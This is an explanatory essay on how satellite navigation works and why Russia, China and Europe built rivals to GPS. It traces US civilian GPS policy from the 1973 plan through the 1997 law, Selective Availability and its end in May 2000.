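# Why Russia, China and Europe built rivals to free GPS, and what that suggests for AI

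## How satellite navigation works and who runs the four global systems

Satellite navigation uses radio signals broadcast by satellites to find a position on Earth and the exact time. The best-known system is the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the United States built for its armed forces and which civilians everywhere now use in phones, cars, ships, aircraft and farm machinery. Telephone networks and banks often use it only as a clock. Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and the European Union's Galileo are the other three global satellite navigation systems. A system is global if a receiver anywhere on Earth can work out its position and the time from that system alone.

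The United States offers the civilian GPS signal free to the whole world, yet Russia, China and the European Union each pay for a complete system of their own. Knowing what a free signal gives its users and what its operator still controls helps explain why. Both follow fairly directly from the engineering.

### From a time signal to a position

GPS satellites circle the Earth twice a day at an altitude of about 20,200 km, according to the US government's page *Space Segment*. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts a ranging code and a data message. The ranging code is a fixed pattern of ones and zeros unique to that satellite. The civilian code is 1,023 digits long and is sent at 1.023 million digits a second, so it repeats every thousandth of a second, according to the US Department of Defense's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance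 Standard* (2020). The data message gives the satellite's orbit and the current correction to its clock, and is sent at only 50 bits a second.

A receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming one. The size of the shift is the signal's apparent travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives a distance, or range. A signal from a satellite directly overhead takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

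Light is fast enough to make small timing errors expensive. An error of 100 nanoseconds (a ten-millionth of a second) comes to

0.0000001 s × 299,792,458 m/s ≈ 30 m

of range. An error of one millisecond, which would be respectable for a wristwatch, comes to 300 km. Satellites can carry atomic clocks, but a phone has to make do with a cheap quartz one, and this is why a receiver needs a fourth satellite.

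With a perfect clock, three would normally do. One range places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second range narrows the sphere to a circle, and a third narrows the circle to two points, one of which usually lies far out in space. An imperfect clock spoils this, because its error adds the same unknown length to every range. Engineers therefore call the raw measurement a pseudorange. For satellite number *i* it is

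ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b + εᵢ

where ρᵢ is the pseudorange, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position from the data message, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light, b is the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead, and εᵢ collects whatever other errors remain. That leaves four unknowns, x, y, z and b, and four satellites supply the four equations. The square root means that nobody can solve them by simple elimination, so the receiver starts from a rough guess, calculates what the four pseudoranges would be from there, shifts the guess to shrink the mismatch, and repeats. A few rounds are usually enough. In practice more than four satellites are often in view, and the extra ones help to average out the errors.

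Solving for b, the receiver's clock error, also lets the receiver correct its clock. *GPS Accuracy*, another US government page, reports that a specialised receiver at a fixed location can get the time to within 30 nanoseconds of the US Naval Observatory's clock 95% of the time. Owners of telephone masts and trading systems get close to the accuracy of an atomic clock for the price of an antenna and a circuit board.

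### Where the errors come from

A receiver can correct for an error in its own clock because that error affects every range equally. But if one satellite's clock is off by 100 nanoseconds, one of the four ranges is wrong by 30 metres, which causes an error in the calculated position. Mistakes in the orbit data also cause position errors. A basic receiver can't independently check the satellite clocks or the orbit data, so its accuracy depends on the people who maintain the satellites.

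The GPS controllers work at a master control station at Schriever in Colorado. Monitor stations around the world measure the satellites' signals and send the results there. The controllers estimate each satellite's orbit and clock drift, and ground antennas upload new data messages to the satellites. When a satellite's ranging error grows too quickly, the U.S. Department of Defense standard allows for an unscheduled upload or, in extreme cases, taking the satellite out of service.

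Other errors arise as the signal travels to the ground. The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere, delays the signal by an amount that depends on its frequency. A receiver that picks up two frequencies can compare them to correct for nearly all of the delay, while a single-frequency receiver has to rely on a rough model. A National Academies table from when the United States still deliberately degraded the civilian signal lists a typical ionospheric error of 7 metres for a single-frequency civilian receiver and 0.01 metres for a two-frequency military one. Signals that bounce off buildings add some further error.

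The geometry of the satellites then magnifies the remaining error. A small ranging error shifts the calculated position much further when the satellites are bunched together in one part of the sky than when they are well spread out. In the same table, the military receiver's errors combine to 4.1 metres of range. Multiplying by a typical geometry factor of 2 gives 8.2 metres on the ground, and doubling that to cover roughly 95% of fixes gives 16.4 metres. The largest item was the satellites' own clock and orbit error, at 3.6 metres, which has since shrunk a great deal. According to *GPS Accuracy*, the ranging error of the GPS signals in space on 20 April 2021 averaged 0.643 metres or less 95% of the time, compared with a promised 2 metres. Owners of old receivers benefited without buying anything, because the improvement happened in orbit and at the control station.

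### Why one more user costs nothing

The receiver doesn't need to transmit anything in these steps. It picks up the signal and does arithmetic, much as a ship's navigator takes a bearing from a lighthouse. The satellite uses the same power whether one person or a billion people use the signal, and one user takes nothing away from another. In economic terms, the marginal cost of the service is zero. The U.S. Department of Defense standard describes it as open to an unlimited number of users and free of direct fees.

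The fixed cost of a satellite navigation system continues after launch, because satellites wear out and have to be replaced. The United States has committed to having at least 24 working GPS satellites available 95% of the time. *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026), a briefing from the Space Force unit that operates the GPS satellites, described a plan for up to 22 satellites of the next model, twelve of them already on contract. A country that wants its own system takes on a similar cost for as long as it runs the system, while a country that relies on GPS pays only for receivers.

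One-way broadcasting also means that the operator cannot see who is using the open signal. A phone may report its position to an app maker, but it does so over the mobile network, not through the satellites. Operators' figures for their users are therefore rough. Mediate put GPS users at more than six billion, defined as "everyone with a GPS receiver". For Galileo, the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026) gave more than four billion users, while the European Space Agency's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) gave more than five billion on smartphones alone. The lower number may be old boilerplate. Neither Galileo figure can have come from the satellites, and the systems' users overlap heavily because a modern phone draws on several constellations at once.

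The operator of an open signal cannot see individual users, so it cannot cut one off the way a telephone company can close a customer's account. It can change what everyone receives, or jam reception in one area, which deprives everyone there, including friendly users. A free signal therefore gives users access to the service, but whoever commands the satellites still controls who may use it, how good it is and when it stops.

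### Open and restricted signals

To shut out particular users, an operator needs a second signal that depends on a secret. Every GPS satellite broadcasts both an open signal and a restricted one. The open signal is the coarse/acquisition code, or C/A code, the 1,023-digit pattern described above. The US government publishes it in full, and any manufacturer in any country may build a receiver for it without permission.

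The restricted signal began as the precision code, or P code, which runs ten times faster than the civilian code. The United States can replace it with an encrypted version, the Y code, and engineers write P(Y) for the pair. Without the key, a receiver cannot generate the matching copy it needs to measure its distance from a satellite in the ordinary way. The U.S. Department of Defense says the service built on this code is available primarily to the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Newer satellites add another military signal, the M code. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, says the satellites that carry it are three times as accurate as earlier ones and eight times as resistant to jamming.

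For years the restricted signal gave soldiers more accurate positions than civilians could get, but the gap has mostly closed. According to *GPS Accuracy*, the ranging error of the signals in space is the same for the civilian and military services, and the remaining military advantage comes from using two frequencies where most civilian devices use one. A surveyor with a two-frequency receiver and corrections from ground stations can work to a few centimetres, which is better than the basic military service.

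Encryption still protects against forgery. Anyone with a transmitter can imitate a published code and give nearby receivers a false position, which is called spoofing. A code that depends on a secret key is far harder to fake. Encryption also lets an army jam the open signal around an enemy while still navigating by its own encrypted signal, provided the two are far enough apart in frequency.

Galileo protects the data on its open signal against forgery with a cryptographic signature, through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Any suitable receiver can check that the data came from Galileo without needing a secret key. Galileo also sends out free corrections that make positions more accurate, covering the American satellites as well as its own.

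GPS has been slower to complete its newer civilian signals. In April 2026 Mediate still listed two of them, L2C and L5, as "use at risk", and L5 was flagged as unhealthy so that ordinary receivers would ignore it. The old C/A code was still the only civilian signal that the United States broadcast as fully operational.

### The four systems in late 2026

Official counts of working satellites are not clear-cut, partly because operators keep ageing satellites in orbit as reserves. For GPS, Mediate gave 32 in service and seven in reserve. The U.S. Department of War also gave 32 after another launch that month.

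Russia's Ministry of Defence sponsors GLONASS, according to *GLONASS* by the International Laser Ranging Service, which tracks satellites for scientists. The system uses the same positioning method as GPS. *GLONASS Status and Plans of Development* (2025), by Russia's state space corporation Roscosmos, lists 26 satellites in orbit, 24 of them working, which is exactly the number needed for full global coverage. The defence database Military Periscope's entry, *Global Navigation Satellite System (GLONASS)*, still lists 24 active satellites in early 2026, with four spares.

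BeiDou's satellite count is the least clear. Xinhua's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System to undergo in-orbit upgrade* (2026) and Zhao's *China to upgrade Beidou Satellite System to boost accuracy, services* (2026) both reported 50 operational satellites in March. In April the China Satellite Navigation Office announced the retirement of seven older ones, according to Swift Navigation (2026), a company that sells positioning corrections. Yet Tianjiangshuo's *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System Completes In-Orbit Upgrade* (2026) still reported 50 at the end of July. If the 50 included the retired seven, about 43 remain. Tianjiangshuo also reported accuracy of better than one metre after the upgrade, compared with better than ten metres in March. New software is unlikely to have made ordinary receivers ten times more accurate, so the new figure more probably describes the ranging signal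 or a correction service.

Galileo had about 23 satellites in use in mid-2024, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Constellation Status*. The launch list in the centre's *Programme* shows four more launched that year and two in December 2025. One old satellite left service that same month, leaving about 28. The newest pair was in full service by 23 July 2026, and ESA expected to launch another pair around the end of the year.

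The accuracy figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the systems. The GPS figures give the accuracy of a position on the ground, the BeiDou figure is an upper limit, and the GLONASS figure is a best case. The Galileo figure is the average error of the ranging signal before the atmosphere, the surroundings and the receiver add further error.

| System | Run by | Working satellites | Open service | Restricted service | Typical accuracy |
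|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | US Space Force | 32 (April 2026) | C/A code; L2C and L5 not yet fully operational | Encrypted P(Y) and M codes for US and allied forces | 3 m or better with a good receiver; about 4.9 m on a phone under open sky |
| GLONASS | Russia's Ministry of Defence, with Roscosmos | 24, plus 4 spares (early 2026) | Free civilian signals | Separate signals for the Russian armed forces | 5.6 m at best |
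| BeiDou | China Satellite Navigation Office | 50 by official count (March 2026); perhaps 43 since | Free civilian signals | Authorised service for military and government users | Better than 10 m |
| Galileo | EU Agency for the Space Programme, for the European Commission | About 28 (July 2026) | Open Service, with free corrections and signed data | Public Regulated Service, encrypted, for users whom governments authorise | Ranging error of 0.29 m on two frequencies, 0.53 m on one |

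## How the United States opened GPS to civilians, from the 1973 plan to a promise in law

The evidence suggests that the United States opened GPS to civilians gradually. Its designers already had civilians in mind in 1973. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Fifteen days later the White House announced that civilian aircraft would be able to navigate by GPS. Popular histories often treat this as the moment when the United States opened a closed military system to the world, but the offer to other countries became law only in 1997.

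President Ronald Reagan's deputy press secretary read the brief announcement at a daily briefing. Speakes (1983), in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack*, told reporters that the United States was "prepared to make available to civilian aircraft the facilities of its" satellite system once it became operational, which the White House expected in 1988. He said airliners would get their position in three dimensions. He didn't mention how accurate the service would be, how long it would last or what it would cost.

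The word "free" does not appear in the statement, although later writers often add it. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House, includes "free of charge" in its chronology of the programme, but the statement it reprints ten pages later contains no such wording.

### Civilians in the original plan

GPS began with a memorandum of 17 April 1973, in which Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements ordered the armed services to pool their competing satellite navigation projects in one office led by the Air Force. He also wanted agencies outside the Pentagon to join in the planning and engineers to consider civilian needs when designing the satellites' equipment, according to the excerpt in The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*. The programme's management plan of July 1974 was more definite,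 describing the open C/A code as a navigation signal "in the clear to both the military and civil user".

The armed forces also had a use for an easy signal. The military P code takes a week to repeat and runs to about six trillion digits, so a receiver without a very precise time setting has far too many alignments to try. Because the C/A code has only 1,023 digits, a military receiver could lock on to it first, read a timing mark in the data message, and use that mark to find the right place in the P code.

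This slightly weakens an argument in McLaughlin's *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (1997), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college. McLaughlin treats the existence of two codes as evidence that the Pentagon meant to let civilians use GPS, on its own terms. But the Pentagon would probably have wanted a short code anyway, so the explicit mention of civil users in the 1974 plan is better evidence.

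The planners also had reason to expect that civilians would use GPS, because civilians already used the US Navy's earlier satellite system, Transit. The Navy had built Transit so that missile submarines could fix their position before a launch, and its designers had coded the signals to keep other people out. Civilians wanted to use it so much that the government released the codes in 1967, two years after the system became operational. By 1983, McLaughlin reports, Transit had nearly 39,000 users, of whom only 800 were military.

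Potential savings also favored civilian use of GPS. In 1978 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that GPS could replace many of the government's other navigation systems and save a substantial amount of money. Congress passed a law that year ordering the executive branch to reduce the overlap between the systems. The Pentagon and the Department of Transportation responded with a joint Federal Radionavigation Plan, which scheduled a preliminary decision on which systems to keep for 1983 and a final one for 1986.

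On 7 April 1981 the Secretary of Defense published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, offering the C/A signal to the "worldwide civil/commercial community" once GPS was operational. Users would get the best accuracy that national security allowed. The Pentagon expected this to be 200 metres "spherical error probable", meaning that half of all calculated positions would fall within 200 metres of the true one, and promised to review the figure every year. This offer was broader than the one Speakes read out more than two years later, which covered only aircraft. Pace and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the 1983 statement the first American pronouncement on civilian use. A defence department memorandum on the availability and accuracy of the GPS services also predates the shootdown, by about three months.

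Some civilians were using the signals by then. According to The Space Review, civilians had a receiver called the TI 4100 before 1983. McLaughlin dates the first civilian receiver to 1984 and says it cost $150,000 and took two men to carry. The dates conflict, perhaps because McLaughlin meant the first general retail sales. The earliest civilian market was surveying, which could be done with a half-built constellation. Unlike a pilot, who needs satellites overhead all the time, a surveyor could set up an antenna, wait for enough satellites to come into view and work out the position afterwards, at between a fifth and a tenth of the cost of conventional methods.

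So what did the 1983 statement add? It turned a plan into a public commitment.

A management plan binds nobody outside the programme, and this programme was fragile. The budget dropped GPS entirely for 1980 to 1982 before the Secretary of Defense's office restored it. Reagan's statement put a president's name and a date on the offer and presented it to foreign governments. It also came before the final choice of systems, which the official timetable had left until 1986. McLaughlin calls civilian access a "done deal" by then and sees the announcement as a way to gain a political advantage over Moscow. The decision does seem to have been made already, but a public presidential offer was probably much harder to withdraw than a notice in the gazette.

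### The offers to civil aviation

The Air Force had planned to launch the operational satellites on the Space Shuttle, and the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed them by two years. The first went up in February 1989, and the Pentagon declared the open service ready on 8 December 1993, five years after the planned date of 1988. Until then, GPS was officially a system under development, and the Pentagon could change its signals at its discretion. Afterwards, the Pentagon was to give users 48 hours' notice of any planned interruption in peacetime.

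Foreign users also needed receivers, and until 1991 American manufacturers had to get an individual licence for more than half of their GPS exports. The Department of Commerce then separated civilian receivers from military ones and let manufacturers export the civilian ones without restriction, while military receivers stayed on the munitions list.

On 5 September 1991, the United States made its first detailed offer of GPS to other countries. James Busey, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), presented it in Montreal to a conference of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. He offered GPS to civil aviation worldwide, with an accuracy of 100 metres, for at least ten years from 1993, and said the US government would not charge for it during that period. He argued that developing countries could save millions of dollars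 by not building radio beacons on the ground. But without beacons, they would have less to fall back on if the satellite service stopped.

Busey himself acknowledged that some delegates might fear a sudden withdrawal or high fees, and answered, "If we had anything like that in mind, I wouldn't be here today". He also pointed them to a demonstration of ordinary equipment that could independently check the accuracy of the signals. A country could use such equipment to detect a problem with GPS, but not to fix it.

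In the speech, Busey described GPS as a starting point that other systems would certainly replace, and he welcomed the prospect of more countries launching navigation satellites. He said the international community would have to decide how to build, run and pay for the eventual global system. That came close to offering other countries a share in control of a future system that nobody had designed, but he offered them no say over the satellites already in orbit.

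He did not mention war either. The FAA and the Pentagon covered it in a memorandum of agreement that took effect on 15 May 1992, which Pace and colleagues reprint. The Pentagon agreed to fund and run the open service for civil aviation, but the president and the Secretary of Defense could order otherwise because of "a real or potential threat of war or impairment to national security". Under the agreement, the government would operate its navigation systems for as long as the United States and its allies gained more from them militarily than their adversaries did. In a dire national emergency, it could shut the systems down or change their signals.

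The Pentagon also agreed to get consent from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before making technical changes that might affect aviation safety. The same clause fully preserved the Pentagon's wartime powers, so even the FAA could not object to a military shutdown.

Later offers promised service for longer and came with more conditions. In September 1992 the United States told the ICAO Assembly that it would provide the open service for the foreseeable future. David Hinson, then head of the FAA, set out the terms in a letter to the president of ICAO's Council on 14 October 1994. The service would be continuous, worldwide, free of direct user fees and available to all users of civil aviation without discrimination. It would give their horizontal position to within 100 metres 95% of the time.

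Hinson made the offer subject to available funds, since Congress votes the money each year. He wrote that the United States "expects that it will be able to provide at least 6 years notice" before ending the service. Pace and colleagues call this a pledge, but Hinson's wording is weaker than that. The notice applied only to ending the service altogether, so it gave users no protection against losing the signal for a few weeks during a war.

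In December 1991 ICAO's Council asked its secretary general to start work on an agreement with the countries providing satellite navigation, covering the service's duration and quality. Hinson offered his letter "in lieu of an agreement" and asked ICAO to confirm that it was satisfied. Pace and colleagues list fifteen American international agreements, other than treaties, that mentioned GPS by March 1995. Eleven dealt with maps and charts, and only two, with Australia and New Zealand, were specifically about GPS.

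President Bill Clinton sent a letter of greeting to an ICAO meeting on 16 March 1995. He wrote that the United States remained committed to providing GPS signals to civil aviation and to "other peaceful users", which extended the commitment beyond aviation. He did not say how long the commitment would last or mention price.

### From presidential policy to statute

Pace and colleagues thought this collection of speeches and letters was too loose. They recommended a formal presidential statement, a guarantee of stable funding and no direct charges, so that GPS would become the global standard. They also warned that an unreliable America would encourage foreign alternatives.

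Clinton approved a comprehensive GPS policy in March 1996. The White House's public fact sheet, *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), committed the government to providing the open service continuously, worldwide and free of direct user fees for peaceful civil, commercial and scientific use. It set no end date. Clinton also intended to stop using Selective Availability, the deliberate worldwide degradation of the open signal, within a decade, and it ended in 2000.

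In his speech, Busey had described GPS as a first step towards something international, but five years later the White House wanted other countries to accept GPS and its American add-ons as international standards. It also said that GPS would remain "responsive to the National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon was to develop ways of preventing hostile use without "unduly" disrupting civilians, and the United States would decide how much disruption was undue.

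Congress put the civilian service into law on 18 November 1997. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Global Positioning System* section, requires the Secretary of Defense to maintain and operate the civilian service continuously and worldwide, free of direct user fees. This made the commitment harder to withdraw, because a president can replace a policy alone but needs Congress to remove a statutory duty.

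The duty still leaves the government some flexibility. The open service must meet the performance requirements of the Federal Radionavigation Plan, but the Secretaries of Defense and Transportation write that plan and revise it at least every two years. The word "direct" leaves room for other ways of collecting money, such as excise taxes, which Pace and colleagues had already examined. A later Congress can also amend the law or cut funding for the satellites.

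The same section of the U.S. Code also requires the Secretary of Defense to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS "in a particular area" without hindering peaceful use elsewhere. It gives no equivalent protection to civilians inside the area, sets no limit on the size or duration of this local denial, and does not require the United States to consult the countries affected. Another clause forbids the secretary to accept a restriction from any other American department's regulators if it would harm the military potential of GPS.

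A second law, the Commercial Space Act of 1998, is weaker. According to the government's summary page, *United States Code*, it only "encourages" the continuous worldwide operation of GPS without direct fees and its promotion as an international standard.

President George W. Bush replaced the 1996 policy in December 2004. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *2004 U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Policy* (2004) is now marked as superseded. President Donald Trump signed the newer policy, Space Policy Directive 7, on 15 January 2021. The Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Policy* presents the directive as an extension of the long-standing commitment to free civilian access.

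The White House's *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021) repeats the promise of worldwide service without direct fees, and adds free access to the technical information that manufacturers need to build receivers. It keeps the commitment not to use Selective Availability. It also orders the Pentagon to get better at denying hostile users the signal, without unduly disrupting civilians outside "an area of military or homeland security operations".

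Under two standard clauses at the end, the government will carry out the directive only as far as Congress funds it, and the directive creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A foreign airline or telephone company that lost the signal could not use the directive to get it back.

### Who decides

During these years, Washington gave its own civilian departments a share of the authority over GPS. Until 1993 the Pentagon alone ran the system and set policy for it. A joint task force then recommended a larger civilian role, and the 1996 policy created a board that the Departments of Defense and Transportation jointly chaired. Today its successor is a committee of deputy secretaries from across the US government, chaired by the same two departments. The Pentagon still operates the satellites and is primarily responsible for funding them.

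The 1996 board was to consult foreign governments, and foreign representatives could join a civilian users' committee that exchanged technical information and collected requests. Pace and colleagues favoured talks with Europe and Japan and agreements on levels of service, but recommended that the satellites and their control stations remain under American jurisdiction for the foreseeable future.

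Military allies were the outsiders most closely involved in GPS. Ten NATO countries and Australia had taken part in its development since 1978, and sent staff to the programme office to advise on it and coordinate NATO's uses. Allied forces could use the restricted signal once their governments had signed security agreements with the Pentagon. This gave them better access than civilians had, but the United States controlled the keys and had the authority to switch the signal off.

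## How the United States degraded the civilian signal and why it stopped

From March 1990 to May 2000, the United States deliberately made the free civilian GPS signal less accurate. A feature called Selective Availability added varying errors to the satellites' clocks and orbit data. Military receivers with the right keys could remove the errors, but civilian receivers could only determine horizontal position to within about 100 metres 95% of the time.

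The designers of GPS had not expected to need to degrade the civilian signal. They thought the open C/A code would give positions accurate to about 100 metres and the military code to about 10, and that this difference would be enough to protect the military advantage. Tests with the first satellites showed a much smaller gap. *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset* (National Research Council, 1995) recounts what followed. In the late 1970s a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, but in June 1983 it announced that the figure would be 100 instead. Only the second generation of satellites could degrade the signal, and the Pentagon activated the feature on 25 March 1990.

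### False clocks and false orbits

Selective Availability worked mainly by making each satellite's clock wander, which engineers called dither. The typical range error was 24 metres, which a clock error of only 80 nanoseconds is enough to cause. A second component, epsilon, put false orbit data into the satellite's data message, so receivers had the satellite's position slightly wrong. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) describes the errors as pseudorandom, meaning that they looked random but an authorised receiver could work them out and subtract them.

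Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one dominates. For a civilian receiver, the National Research Council gives

√(24.0² + 7.0² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.7²) ≈ 25.3 m

Here 24.0 is Selective Availability, 7.0 is the ionosphere, 3.6 is the satellites' genuine clock and orbit error, and the small items are receiver noise, reflections and the lower atmosphere. As before, we multiply the total range error by four to allow for satellite geometry and cover about 95% of fixes, which gives a position error of 101.2 metres on the ground. Without Selective Availability, the range error falls to 8.1 metres and the position error to 32.5. Even if a manufacturer had removed every other error, its receiver would still have been off by 96 metres.

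The deliberate errors also made real satellite faults harder to detect. An aircraft receiver with signals from six or more satellites can compare them and reject one that is inconsistent with the rest, but a faulty satellite stands out less when every measured distance may be wrong by 25 metres. The research organisation MITRE calculated that, with 21 satellites operating, this check would be possible for a landing approach without vertical guidance 81% of the time with Selective Availability and 91% of the time without it.

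### How a second receiver could cancel the error

Users could largely correct for Selective Availability because each satellite sent the same false time to everyone. Two receivers near each other therefore had almost exactly the same error at the same moment. If one was at a known location, its operator could measure the error and report it to the other.

This is called differential correction. Suppose a harbour authority sets up a reference station at a precisely surveyed spot. The station's computer uses the broadcast orbit data to calculate how far away the satellite should be, compares this with the distance the receiver measures, and sends out the difference by radio. The numbers below are invented, but the two main errors are the typical sizes given above.

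| | Reference station | Boat 50 km away |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to the satellite | 21,000,000.0 m | 21,018,400.0 m |
| False clock error | +24.0 m | +24.0 m |
| Ionospheric delay | +7.0 m | +7.1 m |
| Receiver's own error | +0.3 m | +0.5 m |
| Measured distance | 21,000,031.3 m | 21,018,431.6 m |
| Correction | −31.3 m (sent) | −31.3 m (applied) |
| Corrected distance | | 21,018,400.3 m |

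The boat's range error drops from 31.6 metres to 0.3. Its receiver repeats the subtraction for every satellite and then solves for its position as usual. If the station's clock is off, every correction shifts by the same amount, which the boat's receiver counts as part of its own clock error.

The false clock error cancels completely. The false orbit data cancel almost completely, leaving a small error because the satellite is at a slightly different angle from each receiver. If the receivers are 50 km apart and at least 20,200 km from the satellite, the angles differ by about 0.0025 radians, so a reported satellite position that is wrong by 100 metres leaves an error of at most about 25 centimetres. The delay from the ionosphere is usually similar at both receivers, so most of it cancels too. Errors from reflections and noise in the boat's own receiver remain, because the station can't measure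 them.

Because the false clock error kept changing, the corrections went stale quickly. It typically accelerated at 0.004 metres per second squared, according to the National Research Council. If the user can tolerate 0.2 metres of staleness, then

0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × t²

and t comes to 10 seconds. Without Selective Availability, a correction would stay fresh for roughly a hundred times as long. The degradation therefore made differential correction more laborious, but it didn't prevent it.

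By the mid-1990s, companies were selling GPS corrections by subscription. *Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton* (1995) listed monthly fees of $50 to $150 for accuracy of about a metre and $250 to $500 for a couple of centimetres.

The US government was also building systems to correct the degraded signal. The Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, was setting up correction stations for ships. The FAA, in the same department, planned the Wide Area Augmentation System, with 24 reference stations across the country and geostationary satellites to broadcast the corrections. It awarded a $475 million development contract in 1995. As Porteous and Kaplan point out, the Department of Transportation was now spending heavily to correct errors that the Department of Defense was adding. In 2000 Gene Conti, an assistant secretary of transportation, put that year's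 spending on such systems at $100 million to $120 million, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000). Running GPS itself cost about $500 million a year.

The FAA would have wanted some correction system even without Selective Availability, and it kept this one after 2000. Conti explained that aviation often needed accuracy of a metre or less, which GPS could not deliver even with an undegraded signal, and pilots also need a prompt warning when a satellite malfunctions. The National Research Council complained only that Selective Availability made the system more expensive and complicated.

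### The Gulf War

Selective Availability had been on for a little over four months when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States turned it off in response to the war that followed, even though the Pentagon had built it for that kind of emergency.

The reason was a shortage of military receivers. The Army owned only about 500 demonstration receivers at the start of the deployment, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*. The standard portable military set, the Manpack, weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000. Scientific American reports that there were 550 of them. The desert had few landmarks and the troops needed receivers quickly, so the Pentagon bought small commercial sets, known as sluggers, that used only the open C/A code.

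Scientific American puts the number of these sets at about 3,500, while the National Research Council says the Pentagon bought more than 10,000 during the war. The lower figure may be an early batch, because the U.S. Department of War describes later contracts for over 8,000 more. Even so, when the ground offensive began in February 1991, only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in the Army's VII Corps had a GPS unit. Some soldiers bought their own, and others reportedly asked their parents to mail them one and taped it to the vehicle.

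None of these sets could remove the errors deliberately added to the signal, so the Pentagon was giving its own troops inaccurate positions. Setting Selective Availability to zero fixed this at once, but the setting applied worldwide, so any Iraqi unit with a shop-bought receiver got the same improvement. The United States set it to zero again for the first stage of its 1994 operation in Haiti.

*The Global Positioning System: Charting the Future* (1995), a joint summary by the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration, called it "anomalous" that the United States degraded the civilian signal in peacetime and lifted the restriction in wartime. In peacetime, the restriction mostly inconvenienced surveyors and sailors. The case against it is not quite conclusive, because with enough military receivers the Pentagon could have left the degradation on and put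 only the Iraqis at a disadvantage. But by 1994 American forces were using tens of thousands of civilian sets, so degradation was likely to hurt them too in the next war.

### The advice to turn it off

Congress had requested the joint study and asked, among other things, whether Selective Availability was working. The Pentagon argued that it was, because an enemy using the open signal got an accuracy of 100 metres instead of about 30, and doing better took effort and skill. It also argued that if an enemy set up a differential station, American forces could find and destroy it or jam its broadcasts.

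The National Research Council was not persuaded. It reasoned that anyone who could build a GPS-guided weapon could also run a differential station to correct the degraded signal, perhaps one that was hard to detect. Commercial correction services already existed around the world, and Russia's GLONASS broadcast an open, undegraded signal. A missile that lands within 100 metres can also do a great deal of damage. If 30-metre accuracy in enemy hands was dangerous enough to justify jamming, so was 100-metre accuracy, and jamming would block the corrected signal as well.

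The council recommended setting Selective Availability to zero immediately and deactivating it after three years, during which the president and the Secretary of Defense could still restore it. It wanted the military signal to stay encrypted. Its members also thought ending Selective Availability might keep others from building rival satellite systems.

Pace and colleagues, in their RAND study of the same year, agreed that differential correction was eroding the protection Selective Availability gave. They had calculated that basic GPS guidance would make a Scud-type missile 20% to 25% more accurate, and that removing Selective Availability would hardly change this because so many other things throw a missile off course. Even so, they advised the government to develop countermeasures before deciding whether to turn it off, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) reported.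 The two studies disagreed mainly about the order of these steps, and the Pentagon followed the order RAND recommended.

Ending the degradation was also expected to increase sales of GPS equipment. According to Porteous and Kaplan, Booz Allen & Hamilton's forecast for the National Research Council put the North American market at $42 billion over about ten years from 1994 if the degradation continued, and $64 billion if it stopped. Dyment assumed that civilian accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20 once Selective Availability ended, but he also listed later improvements from a second frequency and better ground control, so some of the extra $22 billion may be due to those.

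Such forecasts tended to be too high. A survey for the joint study predicted a world market of at least $11 billion by 2000, but in that year the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) valued the market at $8 billion, with just over four million users.

### The decision of 1 May 2000

President Bill Clinton had promised in his 1996 directive to end the degradation by 2006. In December 1998, Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for GPS, asked the military's joint staff for a plan. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies worked on it until February 2000, when they reported that the Pentagon could set Selective Availability to zero. Clinton approved this on 28 April and announced it on 1 May.

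In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that ending the degradation would make civilian positions up to ten times more accurate and serve transport safety, science and commerce worldwide. Threat assessments had found that it would have minimal effect on national security. He also said that the United States had shown it could deny the signals region by region when its security was threatened.

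Money told reporters that the Pentagon had "demonstrated the capability to negate GPS signals in a threat area", and that this was the only thing it had been waiting for. The final convincing test had taken place shortly before the February report. He would not explain the method or say how large an area it could cover. When a reporter suggested Kosovo as an example, he replied that people in the Balkans might lose the signal while people in Berlin or Athens would have no problem. The decision to use the capability would go from the military commander through the Pentagon to the White House.

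Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, and Neal Lane, his science adviser, made broadly the same case in a secret memorandum that Clinton read before deciding, which has since been declassified (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). They reported the Secretary of Defense's finding that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility", and that the Pentagon could block GPS regionally if an unexpected threat appeared. They also gave a reason that the public statement left out. Europe was considering its own system, Galileo, and they wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development".

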